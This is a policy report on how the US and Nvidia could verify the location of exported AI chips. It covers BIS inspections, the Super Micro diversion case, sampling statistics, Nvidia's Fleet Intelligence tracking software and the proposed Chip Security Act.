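Under the proposed procedure, the company first sends BIS or an auditor its export license, shipping and receiving logs, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then count the chips, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the records, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. A visit can be useful even without a list of serial numbers. If a company has bought 10,000 GPUs and its only building has room for 500, the inspectors can ask it to account for the rest.

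Since serial numbers are easy to fake, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. The inspector should first disconnect the server from every outside network, or it could forward the nonce to a GPU in another country. A valid signature then shows that the GPU is in the room, unless someone has copied its key. The procedure takes time, especially for Hopper GPUs, which can attest only in confidential mode, so an inspector could probably test only a few servers per visit.

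### How many inspections BIS can do

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A specialist picks a transaction from export records, and an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, visits the buyer. The officer then recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable, or unverified. The unverified rating covers cases such as a business that the officer couldn't find or enter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks on goods of every kind in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers did about 88 percent of all the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), or about 135 checks per officer. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, according to agency head Kessler's testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*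 (2026). The budget request would also raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that BIS does very few routine checks on AI chips, and notes that a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Many suspected smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia.

BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. That objection to the percentage is fair, but the auditors also found problems with the checks themselves. They reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and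 111 had no supporting records in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find even the officer's trip report. Of 38 checks with an unfavorable rating, seven had not produced an investigative lead.

A June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong found similar weaknesses. According to *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026), BIS managers did not consistently make sure that staff carried out the checks or that supervisors reviewed them on time. Hiring more officers would mean more visits but would not fix the record-keeping.

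Staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes US exports, also carry out some end-use checks. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in a review of firearms exports that BIS had no guidance on separating potentially conflicting duties.

BIS also notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a check. This makes the visit easier to arrange but gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

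### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The company allegedly had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

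The indictment alleges that the defendants then staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. They first used the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto some of the same replicas and their boxes. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations.

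Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), so the charges against them are still allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

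The alleged method suited a warehouse, where nobody expects servers to be running. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of everyone they meet with the names submitted in advance, check labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. Testing the equipment would be the most effective of these against replicas. Inspectors can't unpack and start thousands of servers, but testing a sample is enough if they choose the boxes themselves.

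### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on a list is missing and an inspector picks chips from the list at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of being a chip that is still there. If the picks are independent, all *n* of them will be there with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

To reach a 95 percent chance, the inspector needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), which is about 3/*f* when *f* is small.

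| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 60 random checks have a 95.4 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

The 37 percent row corresponds to Megaspeed, where about 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs were unaccounted for. If all of those had gone to China, seven random checks would very probably have exposed the diversion. Random checks easily detect large diversions, but a company that sells one chip in a thousand will probably go undetected for a long time. Finding one missing chip also doesn't show how many others are missing.

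The formula assumes that the inspector always recognizes a replica. If a replica passes with probability *q*, the effective missing share falls to *f*(1 − *q*). With 5 percent of chips missing and half the replicas passing, 60 checks would find a problem only 78 percent of the time. If inspectors read only the stickers, and every replica has the right sticker, no number of checks will reveal that chips are missing.

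Inspectors also have to choose chips from the whole registry, because sixty checks in one building provide no information about the chips next door. A sample of 299 chips from a national registry might be spread across a hundred addresses, but inspectors can travel less by checking chips over video or asking owners to send them in.

### Fixed cameras and video walkthroughs

Fixed cameras let BIS or an auditor monitor remotely whether servers are removed from a room. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-evident housings. Avellar and Grunewald expect video to cost less than visits, though they give no figure. Most of the disruption to the operator comes during installation.

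The obvious way to cheat is to replace the live video with a recording or AI-generated footage. To guard against this, each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate so the auditor could verify which device the footage came from. The camera would also add the time and location to its video, and the auditor would control the encrypted connection. Each camera would be in view of another, so anyone who covered or moved it would appear on video. Laser scanners could add a virtual fence around the racks, so a cheater would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

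However, cameras can't show what is inside a closed server. A technician replacing a GPU module during a repair looks much the same on camera whether the replacement is genuine or not. Footage also wouldn't reveal replicas that were already in the racks when the cameras were installed.

In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor first asks to see the outside of the building and the server rooms, then picks racks for the employee to open and serial numbers to find. Unpredictable requests, such as to hold up a code the auditor has just chosen, make a recording useless and a synthetic video harder to produce. Nothing has to be installed, so this method suits small sites and warehouses, or a quick follow-up when something looks wrong.

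Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as medium in effectiveness. That may be too high for walkthroughs unless the auditor asks for more than labels. An employee could hold up a replica in the real warehouse, and the location data in the video may depend on satellite signals that are easy to imitate. Asking the employee to start a randomly chosen server would expose a non-working replica, but the auditor couldn't be sure that a signed reply came from that server unless the employee also disconnected it from the network.

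### Requests to return a chip

BIS could also have owners send their chips to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS or an auditor draw serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the owners of those chips 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Staff there would check the identifiers and return the chips. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would trigger an investigation or an on-site visit.

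The short deadline is meant to stop an owner from fetching the chip from a prohibited country, but it may not always be short enough. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a courier and a cooperative customer might manage it for one chip. Repeating this for every request would be much harder, and each trip would give customs officers another chance to find the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, to make it harder to ship the chip from an unauthorized location.

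The owner could instead send a replica, or a different GPU with the requested serial number on it. Embassy staff would need training to recognize such substitutions, along with secure storage and standard procedures for receiving chips. Using a test server to check the GPU's signature on a nonce would be more reliable than visual inspection, at least for chips with a device key. Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate the cost, but they call the scheme a meaningful administrative investment and suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

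They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centers already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year among the 1,056 in the supercomputing study. If BIS requested 299 chips every quarter from a registry of a million, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would be asked for about 12 a year, compared with about 45 it would replace anyway because of faults.

That comparison covers how often operators remove chips, but not how urgently. A technician can often schedule a repair for a convenient time, whereas a 24-hour deadline might interrupt a job running on thousands of GPUs. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, though someone would still have to stop the server to install them. In newer products that combine the CPU and GPU, the operator might have to send the whole unit. Even so, a dozen interruptions a year seems tolerable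 for a company with 10,000 GPUs, and BIS could use the method to check chips that have never been online.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

Chips in transit can't respond to landmark servers and aren't yet installed where cameras can monitor them. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some advanced chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, which recounts the Reuters report, names BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as agencies that may have taken part. Dell said it was unaware of government trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

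According to Reason, investigators need either a warrant or the company's consent to place a tracker in a shipment, and with a warrant they don't have to tell the company. Investigators put trackers only in selected shipments that were already under investigation. The main resource this takes is probably their time, since they must identify a suspect shipment, get access to it and follow the signal.

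A tracker can show where a shipment goes after its official destination, which is good evidence for a prosecution. But it reports only its own location, so a tracker in the original packaging doesn't help if a logistics firm moves the servers into unmarked boxes, as in the scheme prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. A tracker hidden inside a server would survive repacking, but a smuggler who opened the server could find it. Walls or a dead battery can also stop the signal. Trackers are therefore useful for following up a suspicion, but not for routinely checking a million chips.

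### Accredited private auditors

Under Grunewald's proposal, private firms would do the inspections that BIS lacks the staff for. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor could be an accounting firm, a testing company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or a new specialist. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize a firm that failed to carry it out. BIS could impose the requirement as a license condition, or let exporters ship without a license if an auditor oversaw the goods.

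Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, nearly half as many as BIS carried out for all goods in fiscal year 2025. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. This is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a team that must fly in and start up servers, but more plausible for a local firm. Even at ten times that price, the audits would cost $25 per chip a year. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the program.

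Because the importer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that reports many violations may lose customers to one that reports few. BIS can punish an auditor that doesn't follow its plan, but this only partly solves the problem, because an auditor can make every scheduled visit without looking very hard.

Evidence from the clothing industry suggests that it matters who employs the auditor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global brand obtained auditors to check its suppliers' working conditions, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. The brand was checking its suppliers, so the closest equivalent for chips would be inspectors employed by BIS, not by the importer.

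BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to importers at random and paying the auditors from a common fee. It could also repeat a small share of the inspections without telling the auditor which ones. Repeating one in 20 would mean 42 visits a year for every million chips, which even BIS's current overseas staff could probably manage.

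## Nvidia's tracking software and the chips it does not cover

Private auditors and return requests are still proposals, but Nvidia's tracking software already runs on some customers' servers. The software, Fleet Intelligence, is a free monitoring service that began as a maintenance tool and that Nvidia now also presents as a defense against smuggling. By the end of November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, probably less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Chips that have already been smuggled are very unlikely to be covered.

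### What the customer installs

The service consists of a program called an agent, which runs on each server, and a website that Nvidia hosts. To set up the service, an administrator installs the agent on a Linux server, creates an access token on the website and gives it to the agent. The agent exchanges the token for credentials, which it stores on the server and uses to send data to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the server then appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

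The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, utilization and errors, along with the state of the server's processor, disks and network. Nvidia (2026) says in the notes to the source code that the agent uses less than 1 percent of the processor's time. The agent can read the GPU's settings but not change them. Its code is public, so customers can check what it sends.

Attestation is the software's most valuable feature for tracking. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the agent collects signed reports, and a separate Nvidia service checks them daily or whenever the customer asks. This is a big improvement on the twice-yearly inventory reports that BIS gets from Data Center Validated End Users, because a missing GPU would fail its next daily check.

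Hopper GPUs don't get this check, so for them the service relies on the serial numbers the agent reports. The operator controls the server and could modify the agent to keep reporting GPUs that the operator had already sold. On a Blackwell server, a modified agent would also need valid signatures, which it could get only by forwarding Nvidia's requests to the real GPUs, wherever they were.

### Where the location comes from

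Customers enter one kind of location themselves, by assigning servers to "compute zones", which Nvidia's guide says can be data centers, states or countries. A server's zone is "Unassigned" until someone fills it in. The zones help a company with several buildings find a faulty machine, but for export enforcement they only record where the customer says its servers are.

Nvidia can also estimate location independently. The service uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Neither the user guide nor the agent's command manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, describes the calculation, its typical error or the servers that measure the delays.

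If the agent does the timing, an operator can change the numbers before sending them. Cheating is much harder if Nvidia's servers do the timing and the GPU itself has to answer. On a Hopper server, even a fast reply would be weak evidence of the server's location, because without a signature from the GPU it could come from any nearby computer with a copy of the stored credentials.

### What each party sees

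The customer sees the most, through a dashboard that lists every enrolled server and GPU, their condition and the results of the integrity checks. The customer can also download the inventory as a spreadsheet. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period. An auditor investigating a sale from two years ago might find no records from that time, so a regulator that relied on this data would need to set a minimum retention period.

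Nvidia receives the data because it hosts the service. When it launched the finished product, Nvidia also said it would collect anonymous fault data from all users to help predict failures. It is less clear whether anyone at the company looks for GPUs that have moved or stopped reporting.

BIS has no dashboard of its own. Nvidia's press release of November 30, 2026 described the software as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Voltgrid News noted that the release does not specify whether BIS will get data outside audits. If BIS does not, Nvidia's records could show for months that, for example, a thousand GPUs were missing from a building in Johor before an official asked about them.

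### What happens when someone removes it

An administrator can stop the reporting with a single command, which deletes the server's credentials and the addresses to which the agent sends data. Nvidia then receives nothing more from the server until someone enrolls it again. An administrator can also uninstall the agent using the commands in Nvidia's *DEB Installation*. The GPU keeps working normally in either case.

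A server's last report could still be a useful lead, since it shows which GPUs were in the server and when. But Nvidia's manual recommends the same command for retiring a machine, switching to another monitoring system and fixing login problems. A smuggler who unenrolls a server before shipping it to China therefore leaves the same trace as an honest company that has scrapped one. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the owner for an explanation and check it.

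Servers without an internet connection can run the agent in an offline mode, which saves the data to files on the machine. The operator could hand these files to an auditor, but could also edit them first. An auditor who wanted proof would have to bring a fresh nonce to the site and watch the GPU sign it.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia first described the service in December 2025 as optional software for finding hot spots, failing parts and wasted power. The company did not mention smuggling in its announcement, but it did say that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. The finished version came out in May 2026, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

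The pressure to use Fleet Intelligence began in Southeast Asia. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Registration was optional for providers that did not want that status.

BIS announced its new license requirements for Southeast Asia and Brazil ten days later. Nvidia then reportedly told Dell, Super Micro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates any GPUs, according to a report in The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal,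 2026).

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, and that it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement did not include a start date, a list of GPU models or a penalty for refusing.

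Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server vendor with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to implement the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the wider set of new rules would slow business with honest customers who had already passed background checks.

Huang defended the software before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. In his written statement, he said that Nvidia had deployed the software to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The second claim is easier to support, because the software can detect that an enrolled GPU has gone missing but can prevent the loss only by making a smuggler worry about detection.

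His account of Megaspeed also shows why Nvidia still needs site visits. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, half a year before it announced the software, because of what its staff saw during inspections. Mollman reported that Huang told the committee Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the inspectors see some of the boxes. GPUs in unopened boxes send no data, so the software would not have shown what was inside, though it could have shown that thousands of purchased GPUs had never been switched on.

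### No remote off switch

Nvidia has not announced any way to disable a GPU remotely. In December 2025 it said its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors, partly in response to Chinese fears of hidden controls, and Huang does not propose adding one in his written statement a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that even if Nvidia discovered through the service that some of its GPUs were in China, it could not turn them off. Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

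Nvidia can punish a customer commercially by refusing to sell it more GPUs. According to Faisal, it can also take back an allocation if the data center meant to house the chips falls behind schedule. These measures could hurt a neocloud that wants to grow, but they would do little to a shell company that planned to disappear after one order.

### How large the gap is

Nvidia does not publish the size of its installed base, but at a company conference in October 2025, Huang said it had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China and expected to ship 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure corresponds to about 10 million packages. If Nvidia meets that forecast, it will have sold about 14 million chips from these generations, not counting older ones such as the A100.

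Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world includes other makers' products. Both totals are rough, but the comparison with Fleet Intelligence hardly depends on which one is right:

| Group of chips | Number | 100,000 GPUs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that Megaspeed imported | 136,000 | 74% |
| Hopper GPUs sold outside China | 4 million | 2.5% |
| Frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a known company outside China | 4.5 million | 2.2% |
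| Hopper, Blackwell and early Rubin chips, if Nvidia met its forecast | 14 million | 0.7% |
| Frontier AI chips from all makers | 20.2 million | 0.5% |

One suspected smuggler imported more GPUs than the whole system covered in November 2026. Nvidia says its own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which is also more than the system covered.

Hopper GPUs make up about 4 million of the 14 million, or 29 percent. Nvidia could not attest these GPUs through Fleet Intelligence even if every owner installed the agent. Hopper GPUs probably make up a larger share of diverted chips, because smugglers have had more time to move them.

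Nvidia has not said how many of the enrolled GPUs are in Southeast Asia. Some are probably in the United States, since one of the first customers was Lambda, an American cloud company that uses the service for both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The number of enrolled GPUs that can attest and are in a country with a high risk of diversion could therefore be far below 100,000.

Still, covering 1 percent of all GPUs could be useful. Large American cloud companies own many of the others, keep their own inventories and have little reason to sell GPUs to smugglers. A tool that covered only the neoclouds in Malaysia, but covered all of them, could be very useful despite its low overall share. A better measure would be the share of GPUs in high-risk countries that passed a check in the past week, which Nvidia could calculate by matching its sales records with its enrollment records.

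### The chips left out

Officially, the agent supports only Hopper and newer GPUs, but its compatibility check also accepts Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and Ada Lovelace, released the same year as Hopper. An Ampere chip such as the A100 could therefore probably send basic data, but it could not prove its identity. The older V100 fails the check.

The new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. It does not cover universities, government laboratories, ordinary companies that run their own servers, or the overseas data centers of American firms. A smuggler could avoid the requirement by setting up a company that claims to need GPUs for its own research. In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian buyer received about $2.5 billion of servers. Whether Nvidia would have treated that buyer as a neocloud could have depended on how it described its business.

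The requirement would also have to reach a neocloud that buys from a reseller's reseller, and Nvidia may not know the customer exists. Making each seller pass the condition on to the next buyer would help, but if one reseller failed to do so, the requirement would not reach the buyers after it.

Banks, armed forces and some research centers keep their servers off the internet for security, and they may have good reasons to refuse an agent that sends data to an American company. Their GPUs can be where they should be and still never appear on the dashboard. Inspections are a better way to check these GPUs.

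**Chips already diverted.** Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is more than six times the number of GPUs enrolled, though an H100-equivalent is not quite the same unit as a GPU. The people who run the smuggled chips have no reason to install the software. Nvidia might have the serial number and last report date of a chip that came from an enrolled server, but it would have no such record for chips smuggled before 2025.

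Nvidia's tracking agent needs a running server, so it cannot report GPUs stored in a warehouse. The legality of stock in Hong Kong is especially hard to determine because BIS can now license some sales to China, including Hong Kong. A pallet of H200s there could be a legal delivery awaiting customs clearance or contraband on its way to Shenzhen. An investigator would have to compare the pallet's serial numbers with a license, but most export documents don't list serial numbers.

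Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia hardware. Even if it covered every Nvidia chip, it would miss Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend accelerators, so it could not show how much computing power China has.

### Updates, warranties and amnesties

The most useful software update would let Hopper GPUs attest outside confidential mode. They already have the device keys, so an update could in principle make a proper identity check possible for as many as 4 million GPUs. Nvidia has not announced such an update. No update can give an A100 the same root of trust, because Nvidia did not build it into the silicon.

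An update also helps only if the owner installs it. Nvidia could make installation a condition of getting new drivers or technical support, which would persuade most commercial operators to install it over a year or two. But a smuggler could keep using an old driver or copy a new one from someone else.

Tying registration to the warranty would work best at the moment of sale. Nvidia could activate the warranty only after a GPU passed its first check, within 30 days of delivery. An honest neocloud would run this check anyway while setting up its servers. A shell company that had already sent the servers to China would have nothing to enroll, and non-working replicas of the kind prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case could not sign a reply. Nvidia would learn of the problem within weeks, possibly before it had shipped the next order.

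The threat of losing a warranty is weaker than the threat of losing the next shipment, at least while GPUs are scarce. Warranties also usually expire long before the chip stops working. A buyer of smuggled GPUs in China presumably never expected to send a broken one back to Nvidia, so neither threat has much effect on chips that have already been smuggled.

An amnesty might recover some of the chips that have not reached China. A company in Thailand that had bought used servers without knowing their history could register the GPUs, run attestation on them where possible, and keep using them without a fine. BIS already accepts voluntary disclosures from companies that have broken its rules, so there is some precedent. The amnesty would work better with a single short deadline, because owners who expected a second amnesty would wait for it.

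An amnesty offers almost nothing to the owner of a data center in Shenzhen, who is already beyond the practical reach of US courts. Registering the chips would reveal how they got there and might end the supply. BIS could offer to license the chips in place, but this would reward smuggling and encourage more of it. The remaining option for diverted chips in China is to wait for them to wear out.

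### How fast old chips retire

Waiting for GPUs to fail would take a long time. At the supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45 percent of its GPUs a year, more than 95 percent would still be working after ten years if the rate stayed constant. The failure rate probably rises as chips age, and GPUs under heavier use may fail sooner. But most owners retire a GPU because a newer one does the same work for less money and electricity.

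This incentive is strong for a cloud company with limited power and floor space, but weak for an owner who can't legally buy a replacement. An A100 uses at most about 400 watts, so running it at full power for a year takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $280, not counting cooling and the rest of the server. A new data-center GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. Export controls therefore tend to keep diverted chips that tracking can't reach in use longer.

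Growth in sales also makes the untracked stock younger than one might expect. Suppose that every chip runs for six years, that sales double each year, and that from today every new chip is tracked while no old one is. The untracked chips would retire like this:

| Years from now | Untracked chips still running | Their share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
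| 5 | 51% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

After three years, nearly nine in ten of the old chips would still be running, because buyers bought most of them shortly before tracking began. But they would make up only 11 percent of all chips, and a smaller share of computing power, since newer chips are faster. If sales stayed flat instead, half of the old chips would be gone after three years, but the rest would still make up 50 percent of all chips.

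Which column matters depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to track most of the world's new computing power could make good progress in three years. For one worried about a particular cluster of 50,000 smuggled GPUs, the first percentage is more relevant, but it is optimistic because the owner may run them for more than six years. Each year that Nvidia sells chips without tracking them also moves the whole table back by a year and, while sales are doubling, roughly doubles the number of chips in the first row.

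## United States bills that would require location verification

No US law requires chip companies to check where their products are after a sale, so Nvidia could drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate) would require such checks for AI chips outside the United States. As of December 5, 2026, it had not become law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

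Recent versions of the bill would allow several ways to comply, including delay-based location verification, audits, and a trusted company's certification that none of its chips is missing. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the amount of tracking would depend mostly on the rule it wrote. Supporters and opponents still often describe the bill as a tracking mandate.

### How the text has changed

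Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025. It gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips and to require license holders to promptly report credible information about diversion or tampering, according to the text on congress.wiki.

Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft, extended both deadlines to one year and added audits and company certifications as ways to comply. It required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which leaves room for in-person inspections. The draft also removed two topics from a planned study of stronger mechanisms: how to verify what a chip is computing, and how to change the way illegally acquired chips work.

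In August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) adapted the text for that year's defense bill. The draft was visibly unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to complete the study but only one to report the results, and a drafter's question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep was still in the text. The proposal did not become law that year.

On March 26, 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0. Three months later, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further revision as an addition to the new defense bill. The main changes were:

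| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What a check must establish | Location | Location | Whether the chip was illegally diverted to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Rule on reporting problems | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
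| Deadline for the study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

### Which chips and sales the bill covers

The June 2026 amendment covers AI chips and computers containing them, as categorized in the existing export controls, and also "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes CPUs, network switches, and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. A gaming card such as the RTX 5090 would probably be exempt, even if a buyer installed large numbers of them in a data center.

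The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Covering transfers within a country would address one of the gaps in custody records, the sale of a used server to a dealer in the same country. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips that arrived abroad before the law took effect and stayed with the same owner.

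The bill does not specify who must carry out the checks. This is a large gap, because the designer, the server maker and the data center operator each have only part of the information. Foundries such as TSMC are exempt unless they also design the chip, which suggests that much of the work would fall to Nvidia and its competitors. Commerce would have to ask for public comments on which companies the rule should cover and how they should share information.

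### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The bill's term for a check is "chip security mechanism", and the June amendment lists four kinds:

- **Audits or inventories.** Someone periodically checks the chips at the end user's approved site. The amendment does not require this person to be independent of the operator.
- **Company certifications.** A company with a US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. The bill calls these "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not messages signed with a chip's device key.
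- **Delay-based location verification.** This requires a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware.
- **Anything else that Commerce finds convincing.** The method must show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The certification option is written mainly for large American cloud companies. They would have to show that they continuously control the chips, including during repair and disposal. This seems reasonable for a company that runs its own buildings and keeps its own inventory. It is less clear what a "reliable" foreign company would have to show, because the continuous-control condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

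A destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The change from verifying location to ruling out these destinations suits delay measurement, which can exclude a distant country much more easily than it can confirm an address. However, the check would not have to detect a GPU illegally moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, even if Indonesia was only a stop on the way to China.

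Commerce could vary the required mechanisms by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, it might accept certifications from an American cloud company in Germany but require timed replies from a new neocloud in Malaysia. Two other clauses limit what it could demand. The mechanisms must be feasible and appropriate on the day the bill becomes law, and the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself must send to Congress within 210 days. The March text instead required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". If Commerce recommended little more than annual inventories, the June amendment would give Congress few grounds to complain that the rule was too weak.

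The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an allowed area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them either, because it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. But a rule based on this bill would almost certainly use existing keys and firmware rather than the tamper-resistant enclosures or execution leases that researchers have proposed.

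### The duty to report diversion or tampering

The original bill would have required a license holder to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. The information could have come from any source, including an email from a worried employee.

The March 2026 text would instead require a company to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This duty is broader because a company would eventually have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if someone had simply unplugged it. It is also narrower, since a seller who learned that a Malaysian customer had passed its GPUs to a different Malaysian company would have nothing to report under this clause.

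Huizenga's June amendment says the final rule "may include" the reporting requirement, where the March text said it "includes" the requirement. Commerce could therefore require checks without requiring anyone to report the failures. BIS might then have to ask for a company's records to learn that chips were missing, as with Fleet Intelligence.

### The study of stronger mechanisms and Commerce's powers

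Within two years of the bill becoming law, and annually for the next three years, Commerce would have to assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms. It would examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on a chip's performance, and whether they created new security flaws. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method "at-scale". This is the right measure because large smugglers benefit most from tricks whose cost they can spread over many chips.

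Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms within another two years. The assessments would also include recommendations on whether to relax export controls for countries that receive chips with such mechanisms. The possibility of looser controls is part of the bill's appeal to companies that want to sell more abroad.

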